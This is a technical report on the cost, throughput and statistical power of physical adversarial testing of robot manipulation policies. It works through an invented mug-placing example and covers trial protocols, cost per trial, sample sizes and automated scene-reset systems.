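# Cost, Throughput and Statistical Power of Physical Adversarial Robot Testing

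## What is a physical adversarial test of a robot?

A physical adversarial test of a robot is an experiment in which a person deliberately disturbs a real robot while it works and records whether it fails. The robot is usually an arm with a gripper, doing a task such as picking up a bottle or folding a towel. It is controlled by a policy, a learned program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Many policies learn from recordings of people steering the robot through the task. Objects seldom slide away at the last moment in these recordings, so a policy can do well when nobody interferes and still fail when someone does. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which an arm closes the lid of a trash bin. A policy trained only by imitation succeeded in 93% of trials without interference,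 but in only 7% when a person moved the bin as the gripper approached the lid.

The adversarial tester is the person who chooses disturbances to make the robot fail. People have also played this role in robot training. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), 25 people used a keyboard to try to pull objects from a simulated arm's grip, and on three of five objects the arm learned firmer grasps than it did by practising alone. *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used real robots. One person steered the arm while a second, the "adversarial operator", shifted the objects it was reaching for. In later tests, with ten runs per task, a person again moved the fruit or the plate. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time on average, while the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations never succeeded.

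### One trial from start to finish

This report uses an invented example from here on, in which a robot arm has to pick up a mug from a table and place it on a rack. As the arm reaches for the mug, a tester slides the mug once across the table. In 50 trials, the arm misses the rack six times, which makes this a common failure. It never hits the tester's hand, but that remains possible as a rare failure.

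A trial, or rollout, is one attempt by the policy at the task, from a prepared starting scene to a recorded outcome. The tester first puts the mug, the rack and the arm in an allowed starting position, which nobody can reproduce exactly on real hardware. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning humanoid robots, lists object placement, lighting and hardware wear as small differences that can considerably change a task's difficulty. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend laying a saved photograph of the intended scene over the live camera picture and nudging the objects until the two match. Their own shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after the lab was reorganized it succeeded in none of eight from the same starting scenes. The policy was sensitive to something besides the placement of the objects, though matching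 the scenes did let the researchers notice that something had changed.

Next the tester starts the policy. If the experiment compares several policies, the tester should not know which one is running. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes evaluations with blind evaluators and a random order of policies. Blinding probably matters more in an adversarial test than in an ordinary one, because the tester moves objects by hand during the trial. A tester who hopes the new policy will win may unintentionally slide the mug a little more gently for it.

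The perturbation is the deliberate disturbance during the rollout. In *RL-100* (2025), people dragged, pushed and tapped a box while a robot folded it, and twisted against a robot that was unscrewing something. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a household benchmark that runs mostly in simulation, specifies a case close to the mug example, in which a visible human hand moves the target to another position on the same level of a shelf and lets go as the robot approaches. Huang and colleagues had their operator disturb the object once the gripper came within 15 centimetres of it.

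Even with a trigger, no person repeats a movement exactly. *Spatial Attention* (2026) replaced the hand with a camera slider, set at five different angles, which carried a cube sideways while the robot reached for it. This makes the perturbation repeatable but removes the adversary, because a slider cannot react to the arm's hesitation and move at the worst moment.

When the attempt ends, the tester records the outcome against a written rule. *DexSkin* (Wistreich, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example. The robot had to turn a pen upright in its gripper, after which an experimenter twisted the pen back to horizontal once. The trial counted as a success only if the robot brought the pen to within 30 degrees of vertical before the twist and again after it. A trial can fail under this rule before anyone touches the pen, so the perturbation did not cause all the failures in the perturbed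 condition.

The last step is the scene reset, which returns the objects and the robot to an allowed starting state. Every trial needs one, and the staff time it takes helps explain why samples are small. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual limit for manipulation experiments at 10 to 60 trials.

### Failure rate, confidence bound and power

Six misses in 50 trials is an observed failure rate of 12%. Another 50 trials with the same arm and tester might easily give three misses, or nine. The test is meant to estimate the underlying failure rate, which is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated set of conditions ends in failure. Here those conditions include a tester who slides the mug, so 12% is not an estimate for a kitchen where nobody slides the mug.

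A confidence bound is a limit computed from the data by a method that covers the true value with a stated long-run frequency, such as 95%. If a researcher repeated the whole 50-trial experiment many times and computed a 95% upper bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would lie at or above the true failure rate. The 95% describes the method over many uses, not the probability that one particular bound is right. Bounds are most useful when no failures are observed. The arm never hit the tester's hand in 50 trials, but its true strike rate could still be above zero, and the upper bound on that rate is several percentage points.

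When a test compares two policies, its statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Suppose an improved policy lowers the true rate of missing the rack from 12% to 6%. An experiment with 50 trials of each policy would fail to detect that improvement far more often than it would succeed. A finding of "no significant difference" from such an experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the policies perform equally well.

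### Three aims that need different numbers of trials

People run adversarial tests for at least three reasons: to find a failure, to estimate how often a stated perturbation causes failure, and to compare two policies. The literature on validating autonomous systems has long separated the first two. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three tasks, which are finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding a failure is usually called falsification, which *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) defines as finding any input that makes the system fail.

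One failure is enough for falsification. The tester can improvise by changing the timing or angle after every trial, and can stop at the first failure. Rarer failures usually take more trials to find. If the mug arm's true miss rate were 12% and the slides were independent, the chance of seeing at least one miss would be about 72% in ten trials and 92% in twenty. If the arm struck the tester's hand once in a thousand trials, 50 trials would reveal this only about 5% of the time.

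The tester ends up with proof that the failure can happen, but usually learns little about other failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification algorithms tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. I expect the same of people. A tester who discovers that sliding the object left late makes the arm fail will be tempted to keep repeating that move.

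A video of a robot recovering from a shove shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. *ARSTAG* (2026) includes recordings in which an operator moves the target and the robot still grasps it, but it describes them as selected examples and keeps them separate from its 40-trial success rate.

Estimating a rate takes more discipline and more trials. Testers have to keep the perturbation the same from trial to trial, or draw it from a written list, and count every trial, including uneventful ones. Halving the width of the uncertainty around a rate requires roughly four times as many trials. The estimate applies only to the perturbations tested. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports success rates under human disturbance of 0.7 for placing an orange, 0.8 for flipping an egg and 0.6 for opening a box. Those figures are easier to interpret than the paper's overall average of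 69%, which also covers unfamiliar objects and layouts and depends on the mix of conditions tested.

A comparison may need few trials or very many, depending on the size of the difference. In the pen experiment of Wistreich and colleagues, three of the four policies each succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when nobody interfered, so those trials could not distinguish the three. When the experimenter added a single twist, the policy that used the full touch sensor again succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while the other three policies succeeded in none. Twenty trials per policy are plenty to detect a difference that large.

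Most gaps in success rate are smaller. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), assuming 80% power and a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. A team at Toyota Research Institute runs 50 hardware trials per task, policy and condition, and even that is a lot by the field's standards. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the same team's warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

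### Why the rules come before the count

To interpret these numbers, we need to know what counts as a failure, which can be hard to decide. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a trial in which three members of their team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated over the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the observers called the trial a failure and the third called it a success. Trials with the mug arm can be similarly ambiguous, for example when a mug lands on the rack and topples a second later.

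Failure is even harder to define when the robot recovers from a mistake, which happens often in adversarial tests. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) shows one such rollout frame by frame. A hand shifts the target board while the robot approaches, the robot misses the new position, then it realigns above the slot and completes the insertion. Whether that trial contains a failure depends on whether the scoring rule applies to the first attempt or the final state.

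The definition of a trial can change the success rate substantially. In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), the same policy succeeded 47.0% of the time on average across six simulated tasks with one attempt per trial, and 59.1% with up to five attempts and no scene reset between them. Some scores include points for partial progress, so they are not success rates. For example, a score of 30.0 on Mao and colleagues' disturbance tasks does not mean that the robot finished 30% of its trials.

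The test must also specify which perturbations are allowed, because the failure rate depends on them. A tester with no limits can make the arm fail every time by taking the mug away, and we would learn nothing about the arm from that 100% failure rate, while a tester who may move the mug by only a millimetre will hardly ever make it fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote down their rule, which set five new poses for the trash bin and three trials at each, and the bin was moved while the gripper approached the lid.

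A rule for sliding the mug would have to specify the number of slides, their directions, the maximum distance, the timing, and what the tester's hand does afterwards. If the tester must pull the hand away at once, the arm will rarely have a chance to hit it, so a record of no strikes in 50 trials would reflect the tester's caution as much as the arm's behaviour.

Writing all this down in advance matters because it is hard to make neutral choices after seeing the results. Suppose the lab reviews the six misses and decides that the tester slid the mug unfairly fast in three of them. Discarding those three roughly halves the failure rate. The decision may be sincere, but nobody checked the 44 successes for slides that were unfairly slow. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that the person who designed the behaviour should write the success criteria and somebody else should do the scoring, since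 a second person is more likely to notice ambiguities in the criteria. *Mulligan* (2026) follows their advice on criteria and matched starting scenes.

Discarding trials is acceptable when their outcomes cannot influence the choice. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) dropped five blocks of trials before scoring them because the starting layouts could not be reproduced reliably.

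A tester can still improvise under fixed rules, as long as the lab doesn't count the improvised trials. It makes sense to explore first, letting the tester try anything safe. If late slides to the left make the arm fail, the lab can add "one late slide to the left" to the rules and run a fresh set of trials. The new total must leave out the exploratory trials, because the lab chose the rule based on the failures in them.

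## What does one trial cost, and how many do researchers run?

Each fresh set of trials under fixed rules means hours of work beside the robot. The staff's time is usually the bottleneck, but the robot also wears out, and the lab pays for the test station whether or not anyone is using it. A rough formula for one trial is:

cost per trial = (staff present × hourly pay × cycle time) + parts and repairs + (hourly cost of the station × cycle time)

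The cycle time is the clock time from the start of one trial to the start of the next, including setup, the run, the scene reset, scoring and any waiting. The station's hourly cost is the yearly cost of the robot, cameras, floor space and upkeep, divided by the hours of use that year. Each trial is therefore more expensive if the robot stands idle most of the year.

### What the mug test costs

The mug test needs two people, because a tester who is sliding the mug can't also reliably watch the whole arm and press the stop button. Suppose setup takes one minute, the run one minute, the reset a minute and a half, and scoring half a minute. The cycle time is then four minutes, or 15 trials an hour. At that rate, fifty trials take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or 6.7 staff-hours, and three hundred take 20 hours, or 40 staff-hours.

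Suppose the lab pays $50 an hour per person, the station costs $30 an hour, and parts and repairs come to $1 a trial. These prices are invented to show which costs matter. Each trial then costs $6.67 for staff and $2 for the station, which brings the total to about $9.70 with parts and repairs. At that rate, 50 trials cost about $480 and 300 trials about $2,900.

People spend most of the cycle handling objects and writing things down, and neither a faster arm nor a better policy would shorten that work. If the arm did its part in half the time, the cycle would shrink from 4 minutes to 3.5 and the cost of a trial would fall by about 11%. Doing without the second person would cut the cost by about a third.

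The number of conditions matters even more. Suppose the lab compares two policies under four perturbations (early and late slides, to the left and right), with 50 trials of each combination. That is 400 trials, which take almost 27 hours of clock time and 53 staff-hours. A third policy would add another 27 staff-hours.

### Cycle times in practice

OpenVLA is a 2024 policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing it with other policies took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions, and that people spent more than 100 hours resetting scenes, running policies and recording results. That is roughly 2.4 minutes of labour per rollout, though both figures are rounded lower limits. The mug test uses eight minutes of labour per trial, more than three times as much,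 because it has a longer cycle and a second person.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that researchers test many versions of a policy during development, so the total amount of testing can be several times what the published evaluation required. A single trial may take a few minutes, but thoroughly evaluating one version across many tasks can take days, and someone normally has to be present throughout.

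Some tasks are much quicker. In *RoboPSer* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), robot hands learned to spin pens, and a person could put the pen back within seconds. The paper's time estimates for collecting training rollouts allowed three seconds for each reset. Rollouts lasted about 3 to 20 seconds on four of the tasks, and a rollout plus its reset took at most 30 seconds on every task in that comparison. At that pace, a person could run at least 120 rollouts an hour, eight times the rate of the mug test.

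The hand could not run continuously, however, so the estimates include a 30-minute cooldown after every 30 minutes of operation, except at the end. If *N* is the number of rollouts and *t* the length of one in seconds, human effort in hours is *H* = *N*(*t* + 3)/3600. The experiment occupies the hand for *H* plus half an hour per cooldown. For 300 rollouts of 20 seconds, *H* is 1.9 hours and there are three cooldowns, for a total of 3.4 hours. A lab with two hands could test one while the other cools, which would nearly eliminate the waiting but double the equipment.

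Robots controlled by a language-model agent are among the slowest to test. The agent is a general-purpose AI model that looks at camera images, reasons about them and issues commands one at a time. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such an agent on two simulated benchmarks. The median trial took 18.2 minutes on one and 32.8 minutes on the other, although the robot moved for only 26 and 50 seconds respectively. Nearly all the remaining time went to the model's reasoning. Using the model cost an average of $3.27 a trial on the first benchmark and $4.35 on the second.

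On real hardware, the staff's waiting time would cost far more than the model. At the invented wage above, having two people stand by for 18.2 minutes would cost about $30. Fifty such trials would take 30 staff-hours, not counting scene resets, compared with 6.7 staff-hours for the whole mug test. The agent was quicker when Fang and colleagues let it hand most of the movement to a trained policy, with the average simulated episode on the first benchmark taking 2.4 minutes and costing about a dollar.

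Long pauses also make it harder to time changes to the scene. The agent took almost half a minute per command, and the simulated scene stood still while it reasoned. A real scene would not, so a rule such as "slide the mug five seconds after the start" might move the mug long before the arm did anything. It would be safer to tie the slide to the gripper's position, as Huang and colleagues did with their 15-centimetre trigger.

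Scoring can also continue after the robot has stopped. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) used software to count successful placements in about 995 recorded episodes, and a person had to review the 422 in which the software's result differed from the operator's. Such scoring takes staff time but not robot time, so a lab can do it in the evening or give it to someone elsewhere. Working from recordings also makes it fairly easy to get a second opinion. In the pen-spinning study, a colleague who had not helped develop the method rescored 250 trials from video and agreed with every original score.

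### Wear, heat and breakage

The cost of parts and repairs is the hardest term in the formula to estimate, because heat, wear and breakage have different effects. Heat adds time to the experiment, since the robot recovers when it rests. Each trial wears parts down a little. Breakage is rare but can cost more than the rest of the experiment.

Liu and colleagues did only five long runs on each of the slower tasks because the motors heated up after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous spinning. To limit wear and gradual changes in how the hand behaved, they generally capped practice at 4,400 rollouts per task, though they took one variant of the method to 6,400. They abandoned one spinning style because its forceful movements destabilized the hardware.

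The team normally ran 50 test trials per task, but ran only 10 to 40 for some tests with unfamiliar objects, to limit wear on the hand and keep it from heating up. Wear was also one reason they trained each version of the policy only once. Their results therefore show how reliably one trained policy works, but even with more trials they could not have shown how much a second training run would have differed.

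Adversarial trials probably put more strain on a robot than ordinary ones. A tester who pushes the arm loads its joints from outside, and one who moves an object late may cause the gripper to hit the table. The extra strain is difficult to estimate without measuring the pushes. The testers who disturbed the pen-spinning hand pushed and dragged the object without measuring the forces, so another lab can't use the results to estimate how much force its own hand would have to withstand.

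Breakage is hard to budget for because it is rare and expensive. Suppose a $100 set of rubber fingertips lasts 200 trials, and one trial in a thousand ends in a collision that ruins a $3,000 gripper. The fingertips add 50 cents a trial, and the collisions add $3 on average. But a lab that runs 50 trials has about a 95% chance of seeing no such collision, and would then leave this cost out if it budgeted from that experiment alone. Several years of maintenance records from the whole lab are a better guide.

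Humanoid robots add the risk of a fall. In the *CLIFT* experiments, a humanoid had to balance with its whole body even while working at a table. A shove that makes a bolted-down arm miss a cup might knock a humanoid over, so a careful lab would want a safety frame or a third person to catch it. Either would raise the cost of every trial, including the many in which the robot doesn't fall.

Fear of breakage can also change what the test measures. A lab that can't afford a new gripper will write gentler rules for its testers, and the failure rate it reports will apply only to gentle perturbations. This is a reasonable choice, but readers need to know about it.

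Some researchers conclude that most safety testing should not be done on hardware. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, argue that physical damage is too costly and too hard to undo for robots to learn safety mainly from real failures. They ran more than 23,000 evaluation rollouts of household tasks, most of them in simulation, and checked whether the same problems appeared on a physical arm. At the pace of the mug test, 23,000 physical trials would take about 3,070 staff-hours even if nothing broke. That is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, which is more than an ordinary lab would spend on one paper.

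### How many trials researchers run

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested policies like OpenVLA on real robots. They usually used 10 to 20 trials per condition. None gave confidence intervals or used a statistical test that paired trials of one policy with trials of another. The Toyota Research Institute study, which he lists separately, did report uncertainty.

The number of trials per task can be small even when the whole evaluation is large. According to the survey, the evaluation of Google's RT-2 policy included about 6,000 trials, but only around 10 to 15 per task. The real-robot tests of OpenVLA had about 10 trials per task, although the whole evaluation exceeded 2,500 rollouts. The teams covered many tasks instead of measuring a few precisely. That makes sense for finding out which tasks a policy can do at all, but it works less well for an adversarial test,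 which often has to measure how much one particular disturbance reduces performance.

Even 15 trials may include very little repetition. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a policy for humanoid robots, the survey lists 15 real trials per task, with three trials for each of five objects. If the policy failed every trial with one object and succeeded on all the others, its overall success rate would be 80%, but the evidence about the difficult object would come from only three trials. Mobile ALOHA, another robot in the survey, had 20 trials on most tasks but only five on cooking shrimp, perhaps because each of those trials used up food and dirtied a pan.

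Going from 20 to 50 trials in one condition of the mug test takes four more staff-hours, or two hours for two people, which most labs could manage. With ten tasks and three policies, though, the same increase applies to 30 conditions and takes 120 staff-hours. A lab with a fixed budget has to choose between more trials per condition and more conditions, and the survey suggests that most choose more conditions.

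Tests with deliberate perturbations have similar sample sizes. The experiments with the moving trash bin, the fruit and the twisted pen had 10 to 20 trials per policy on each task. In the pen-spinning study, people disturbed the hand in 50 trials of one task and 10 trials each of two others, and the hand completed all 70. When the researchers replayed movements recorded from successful trials, without feedback from the hand's joints, at most 16% of the attempts succeeded. A few dozen trials are enough to show a gap that large, but they provide much less evidence about whether the hand would fail once in 50 disturbed trials or once in 500.

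Larger samples are easier to justify when the trials also supply training data. In each round of training, *CLIFT* ran 100 rollouts on each of three tasks, using them both to measure the current policy's success rate and to train the next version. At the pace of the mug test, those 300 rollouts would take 40 staff-hours, which is a lot for measurement alone. A lab could also train on the disturbed trials from an adversarial test, but it would still need fresh trials to measure the new policy.

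### Getting more out of each trial

Each trial takes eight minutes of labour, so recording only "success" or "failure" is wasteful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that many papers give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. Few papers describe how the robot failed or include statistical analysis. Most of this information takes almost no extra work to collect, since somebody is already standing next to the robot.

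They recommend that the evaluator answer a short list of yes-or-no questions during each trial. In their example, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials (17%), but the answers showed that it had picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, and that it usually failed when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards. These details are much more useful to a developer than the success rate alone.

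For the mug arm, the list might include whether the gripper touched the mug after the slide, whether it lifted the mug, and whether it came near the tester's hand. The answers would distinguish an arm that never responds to the slide from one that follows the mug but places it badly. The two arms would need different repairs even if both missed the rack six times in 50 trials.

Sensors can supply some of the answers automatically. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what sensor readings must do over time. One rule required a bowl-pushing robot to keep its hand above a certain height whenever the robot was in contact with something. Software calculated whether each rollout broke the rule and by how much. A similar rule could track the distance between the mug arm and the tester's hand. This would distinguish fifty trials in which the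 arm stayed 30 centimetres away from fifty in which it repeatedly passed within one centimetre, which look the same in a table of failures if the arm never struck the hand. Estimating a strike rate from near misses would require further assumptions.

Some of their other recommendations do take time. They advise running all the policies in the same session and switching between them from trial to trial, so that changes in the light or the room affect every policy. They also want the same person or group to do all the scoring, but not the people who recorded the demonstrations, who know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well. In an adversarial test, there is another reason to exclude these people, since they probably also know which slides the robot can handle.

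The advice to use one session limits how many trials a comparison can include. In the mug test, two policies with 50 trials each take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. With 300 trials each, the comparison would take 40 hours, spread over a week or more. The lab can still alternate the policies within each day, and it should, because testing one policy on Monday and the other on Tuesday would make any difference between the days look like a difference between the policies.

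A report of an adversarial test should also state the cycle time, the number of people present, and any trials the lab cut short to protect the robot, so that other labs can work out what it would cost to repeat the test. The trials cut short also matter for the failure rate, since they are likely to be the ones that were going badly.

### Shared test facilities

A shared facility lets many research groups test their policies on the same robots, which spreads the cost of the station over more trials and lowers the third term in the formula. Sharing also removes much of the difficulty of rebuilding another lab's experiment. Zhou and colleagues describe several attempts to standardize tests with cheap robots and 3D-printed objects, but copies of a setup still give different results because policies are so sensitive to lighting and camera angles. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, one policy's completion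 rate was 22 percentage points lower when the camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the workspace than when they were on the same side.

RoboArena and RoboChallenge both test policies on physical robots. Between them, they rank policies by head-to-head comparisons and by success rates in standard tasks. Arkhangelskiy notes that neither gives confidence intervals for its rankings, so visitors can't tell whether first and second place really differ. His own benchmark accepts outside policies and publishes video and sensor readings for every rollout, so others can check the scoring. RoboDojo covers both simulated and real tests, but Fang and colleagues ran only simulated trials on it.

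The largest plan is RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes a social media post in which the company says the project will offer 10,000 hours of evaluation on more than 100 robots in 140 environments. The project also intends to publish every rollout, including the failures. These figures are second-hand and describe the intended scale, not what the project has delivered.

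If those hours include resets and a trial takes four minutes, 10,000 hours would allow 150,000 trials, or a little over 1,000 per environment. With ten policies in each environment, every policy would get about 107 trials. This would be five to ten times the usual sample in the survey, but still too few to show much about failures that happen once in a thousand trials. Testing each policy under four perturbations would reduce this to about 27 trials per condition.

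Publishing the failures could be as valuable as the extra hours. Someone planning an adversarial test could search the recordings for situations in which a policy nearly dropped an object, and design perturbations around them. They would then need fewer exploratory trials before settling the test's rules. The recordings would be less useful for estimating how often a policy fails under a disturbance, unless the facility had applied that disturbance on purpose and counted every attempt.

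Remote testing also works poorly with an adversary who improvises, because a researcher who sends a policy to a distant robot can't reach over and slide the mug. The facility would have to provide the testers, train them to follow a written rule, and decide which pushes its robots can withstand. It would probably allow only mild ones, since a broken robot delays every group in the queue. Sharing a facility also does little to reduce the labour per trial. If two people had to be present for all 10,000 hours, that would take 20,000 staff-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

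## Can robots reset their own test scenes?

Adding robots doesn't reduce the labour per trial, but having robots reset their own test scenes might. An arm that can move a mug to a rack can often move it back. One of the best-documented attempts is AutoEval, which Zhou and colleagues built to test policies around the clock on a cheap tabletop arm.

### How AutoEval runs a trial

The policy under test first runs for a fixed number of steps. A success classifier then uses the camera image to determine whether the task succeeded. A second policy, trained only to undo the task, moves the objects back. Another classifier checks whether the scene is now in an allowed starting state, and if it isn't, the reset policy tries again. After about three failed attempts, the system messages an on-call person, who fixes the scene and presses a button to restart the loop.

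The success classifier and the reset policy both need examples from the lab's own scene. For the classifier, a person steers the arm through successes and failures while the camera saves about 1,000 images, which takes less than ten minutes. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tune a vision-language model on these images to answer a question about them, such as "Is the drawer open?". They train the reset policy on 50 to 100 demonstrations, which take up to two hours to record and must start from scenes left by both failed and successful trials. The team uses a classifier or reset policy only once it works more than 95% of the time. Setup takes one to three hours of a person's time, and less than five hours including training.

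Some of the reliability comes from much simpler measures. The team taped the drawer and the cloth to the table and put plastic wrap over a toy sink so the gripper wouldn't jam in it. They also limited the force of each joint and kept the arm inside a fixed boundary. If a motor shuts down after a collision, software restarts it.

In a 24-hour run on the drawer scene, one station completed about 850 trials and needed a person three times. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 500 trials a day and doesn't explain the difference. Trial length may account for part of it. Drawer trials lasted at most 70 steps, while trials with a toy eggplant could last 100, so the 60,000 steps in that run would have been enough for only about 600 eggplant trials.

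The drawer station ran about 35 trials an hour, slightly fewer than a person resetting the drawer by hand, but it saves labour because nobody has to stay with it. Zhou and colleagues assume that someone answers a call within 30 minutes during the day and within 8 hours at night, which leaves about 19 useful hours in every 24. They estimate that those 19 hours require three minutes of labour, compared with about 16 hours for a person running the same trials.

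On these figures, running a trial by hand takes about 1.4 minutes of labour, so it takes roughly 130 trials to recover three hours of setup. A lab that tests many policies on the same drawer reaches that number in an afternoon, but one that runs only 50 trials of one adversarial condition before moving to another task would spend more time on setup than it saved.

### How far to trust the scores

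Zhou and colleagues checked AutoEval against human-run tests of six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each combination. The correlation between the two sets of success rates averaged 0.942, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. AutoEval can therefore separate good policies from bad ones, although many of these policies were easy to tell apart. For example, successes in the human-run drawer-opening tests ranged from 0 to 40 out of 50.

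Individual success rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. One policy folded the cloth in 12 of 50 automatic trials but in only 3 of 50 human-run trials. The automatic and human-run success counts were identical in 18 of the 30 comparisons, and the automatic count was higher in 10 of the other 12. Chance could explain some of these differences, but a known error also inflates the automatic count. The team examined 50 automatic eggplant trials and found three with wrong scores, all false successes that followed a failed reset. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous trial, the next trial looks like a success whatever the policy does.

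Three errors in 50 trials amount to six percentage points, as large as the improvement from 12% to 6% in the mug example. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person can review the report on 50 trials in one or two minutes, correcting the scores and removing trials that began with a failed reset.

AutoEval also reruns trials that include a motor failure and reports only those without one, which would cause more trouble in an adversarial test. Many of those 50 trials included a motor failure because the arm had hit something hard. Excluding them may be reasonable when comparing ordinary policies on cheap motors, but hard collisions are among the failures an adversarial tester tries to provoke. Leaving them out would make the policies that collide most often look better than they are.

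Long unattended runs also change how the robot performs. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy on the drawer in nine consecutive rounds of 50 trials each, over about 11 hours. The first seven results stayed within the team's normal variation of about 10% either way. After roughly eight hours the success rate dropped, which they attribute to overheated motors in an arm that costs less than $3,500. They now rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. Without those rests, a lab could easily blame the policy for a drop caused by overheating.

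Gradual ageing had less effect. After two months and about 200 hours of operation, the team repeated its tests of two policies on three tasks, and no result changed by more than three successes in 50.

### Tasks with several steps

AutoEval's tasks can end in only a few ways, so one reset policy can learn to undo them. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies longer tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a lemon inside and closing it. The policy being tested can fail at any step. It may leave the drawer open with the lemon still on its plate, drop the lemon on the table, or put the lemon in but never close the drawer. Each of these scenes needs a different reset. As the task gets longer, the number of possible scenes multiplies, and so does the number of demonstrations a single reset policy would need. Also, if the drawer is closed, a photograph taken after the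 trial can't show whether the lemon is inside.

Their system, HALTER, builds each reset from a library of short skills. The drawer scene has six, including "open the lower drawer" and one that returns the lemon from the table to the plate. A separate policy, trained on 30 to 50 demonstrations of each skill, controls the movements. During the trial, software records every two seconds where each object is and what it is on or in. If an object goes out of view, the software keeps its last known position, which solves the problem of the closed drawer. After the trial, a language model reads these records and decides which skills to run and in what order. The system checks the scene after every skill and calls a person if the expected change hasn't happened.

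Jiang and colleagues tested HALTER on four tasks with 25 trials each. They compared it with their own version of AutoEval, which used a language model for scoring, and with a variant of HALTER that replaced the learned skills with calculated grasps and paths.

| Reset method | Scenes restored | Trials needing a person | Cycle time (seconds) | Operator time for 100 trials (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
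| By hand | not reported | 100 | 53 | 88 |
| AutoEval version | 52% | 46 | 104 | 44 |
| Calculated movements | 65% | 34 | 137 | 29 |
| HALTER | 76% | 25 | 121 | 24 |

HALTER did worse than the calculated movements in a task with a stock pot, restoring the scene in 48% of trials compared with 72%, because its learned skills handled the pot less reliably. It did much better on three new tasks with familiar objects, restoring 74.7% of scenes without any new demonstrations. The AutoEval version restored 1.3%, but that isn't a fair measure of AutoEval in normal use, since a lab would record new reset demonstrations for a new task.

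The cycle times may not all measure the same thing. The paper defines cycle time as the clock time per episode, which should include the policy's attempt at the task. But 100 manual episodes at 53 seconds come to 88 minutes, which is also the paper's figure for 100 manual resets, so the manual row seems to cover only the reset. If the other rows do too, HALTER's resets take 68 seconds longer than a person's. If they include the attempt, the difference is smaller, and HALTER might even be as fast as a person.

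Operator time covers only the resets, so it excludes setup and any time someone has to spend watching the robot. HALTER's 12 skills for the two scenes needed between 360 and 600 demonstrations. At AutoEval's pace of about 100 in two hours, recording them would take 7 to 12 hours, though short skills may go faster. HALTER saved 64 minutes over 100 trials, so a lab would need roughly 700 to 1,100 trials to recover the recording time.

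The system also needs to detect when a reset has failed. HALTER classified its own resets correctly in 91% of trials and the AutoEval version in 78%. Assuming that the systems called a person whenever they classified a reset as failed, and at no other time, these figures imply that HALTER accepted 4 bad scenes out of 100 and the AutoEval version accepted 12. After each of these, the next trial would start from the wrong state without anyone knowing. False alarms are less harmful because they only waste a minute of someone's time.

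### Other ways to avoid a manual reset

Some systems avoid spending robot time on separate resets by letting one task prepare the scene for another. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a general-purpose policy for robot arms, calls this a "policy pool". Putting a gear on a peg sets up the task of taking it off, and vice versa, and both are worth testing. Three gears give nine tasks, because the robot can lift, insert or remove each of them. The scheduler works out which tasks are possible in the current scene and picks one at random. The automatic success detectors were only about 90% accurate, which was good enough for choosing the next task, but people scored the published results by eye.

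*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick et al., 2026) goes further by working without a fixed list of tasks. A vision-language model looks at whatever the last trial left on the table, then writes a new task and a set of yes-or-no scoring questions. Acrylic barriers keep objects within reach. Each station ran 23.0 trials an hour, compared with 14.8 for manual testing, and human effort per 100 trials fell from four hours to five minutes.

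The ranking of five policies correlated strongly (0.94) with the ranking from a separate human-run test, with only two policies in a different order. The success rates differed more. The best policy succeeded in 13.1% of the automatic trials and 31.6% of the manual ones, which used different tasks. The automatic trials are acceptable for ranking policies but not for estimating a failure rate, because their conditions depend partly on what the policy did to the table in earlier trials. Sandhu and colleagues recommend their method for choosing which policies to test manually, and say that tests with controlled starting scenes are still necessary.

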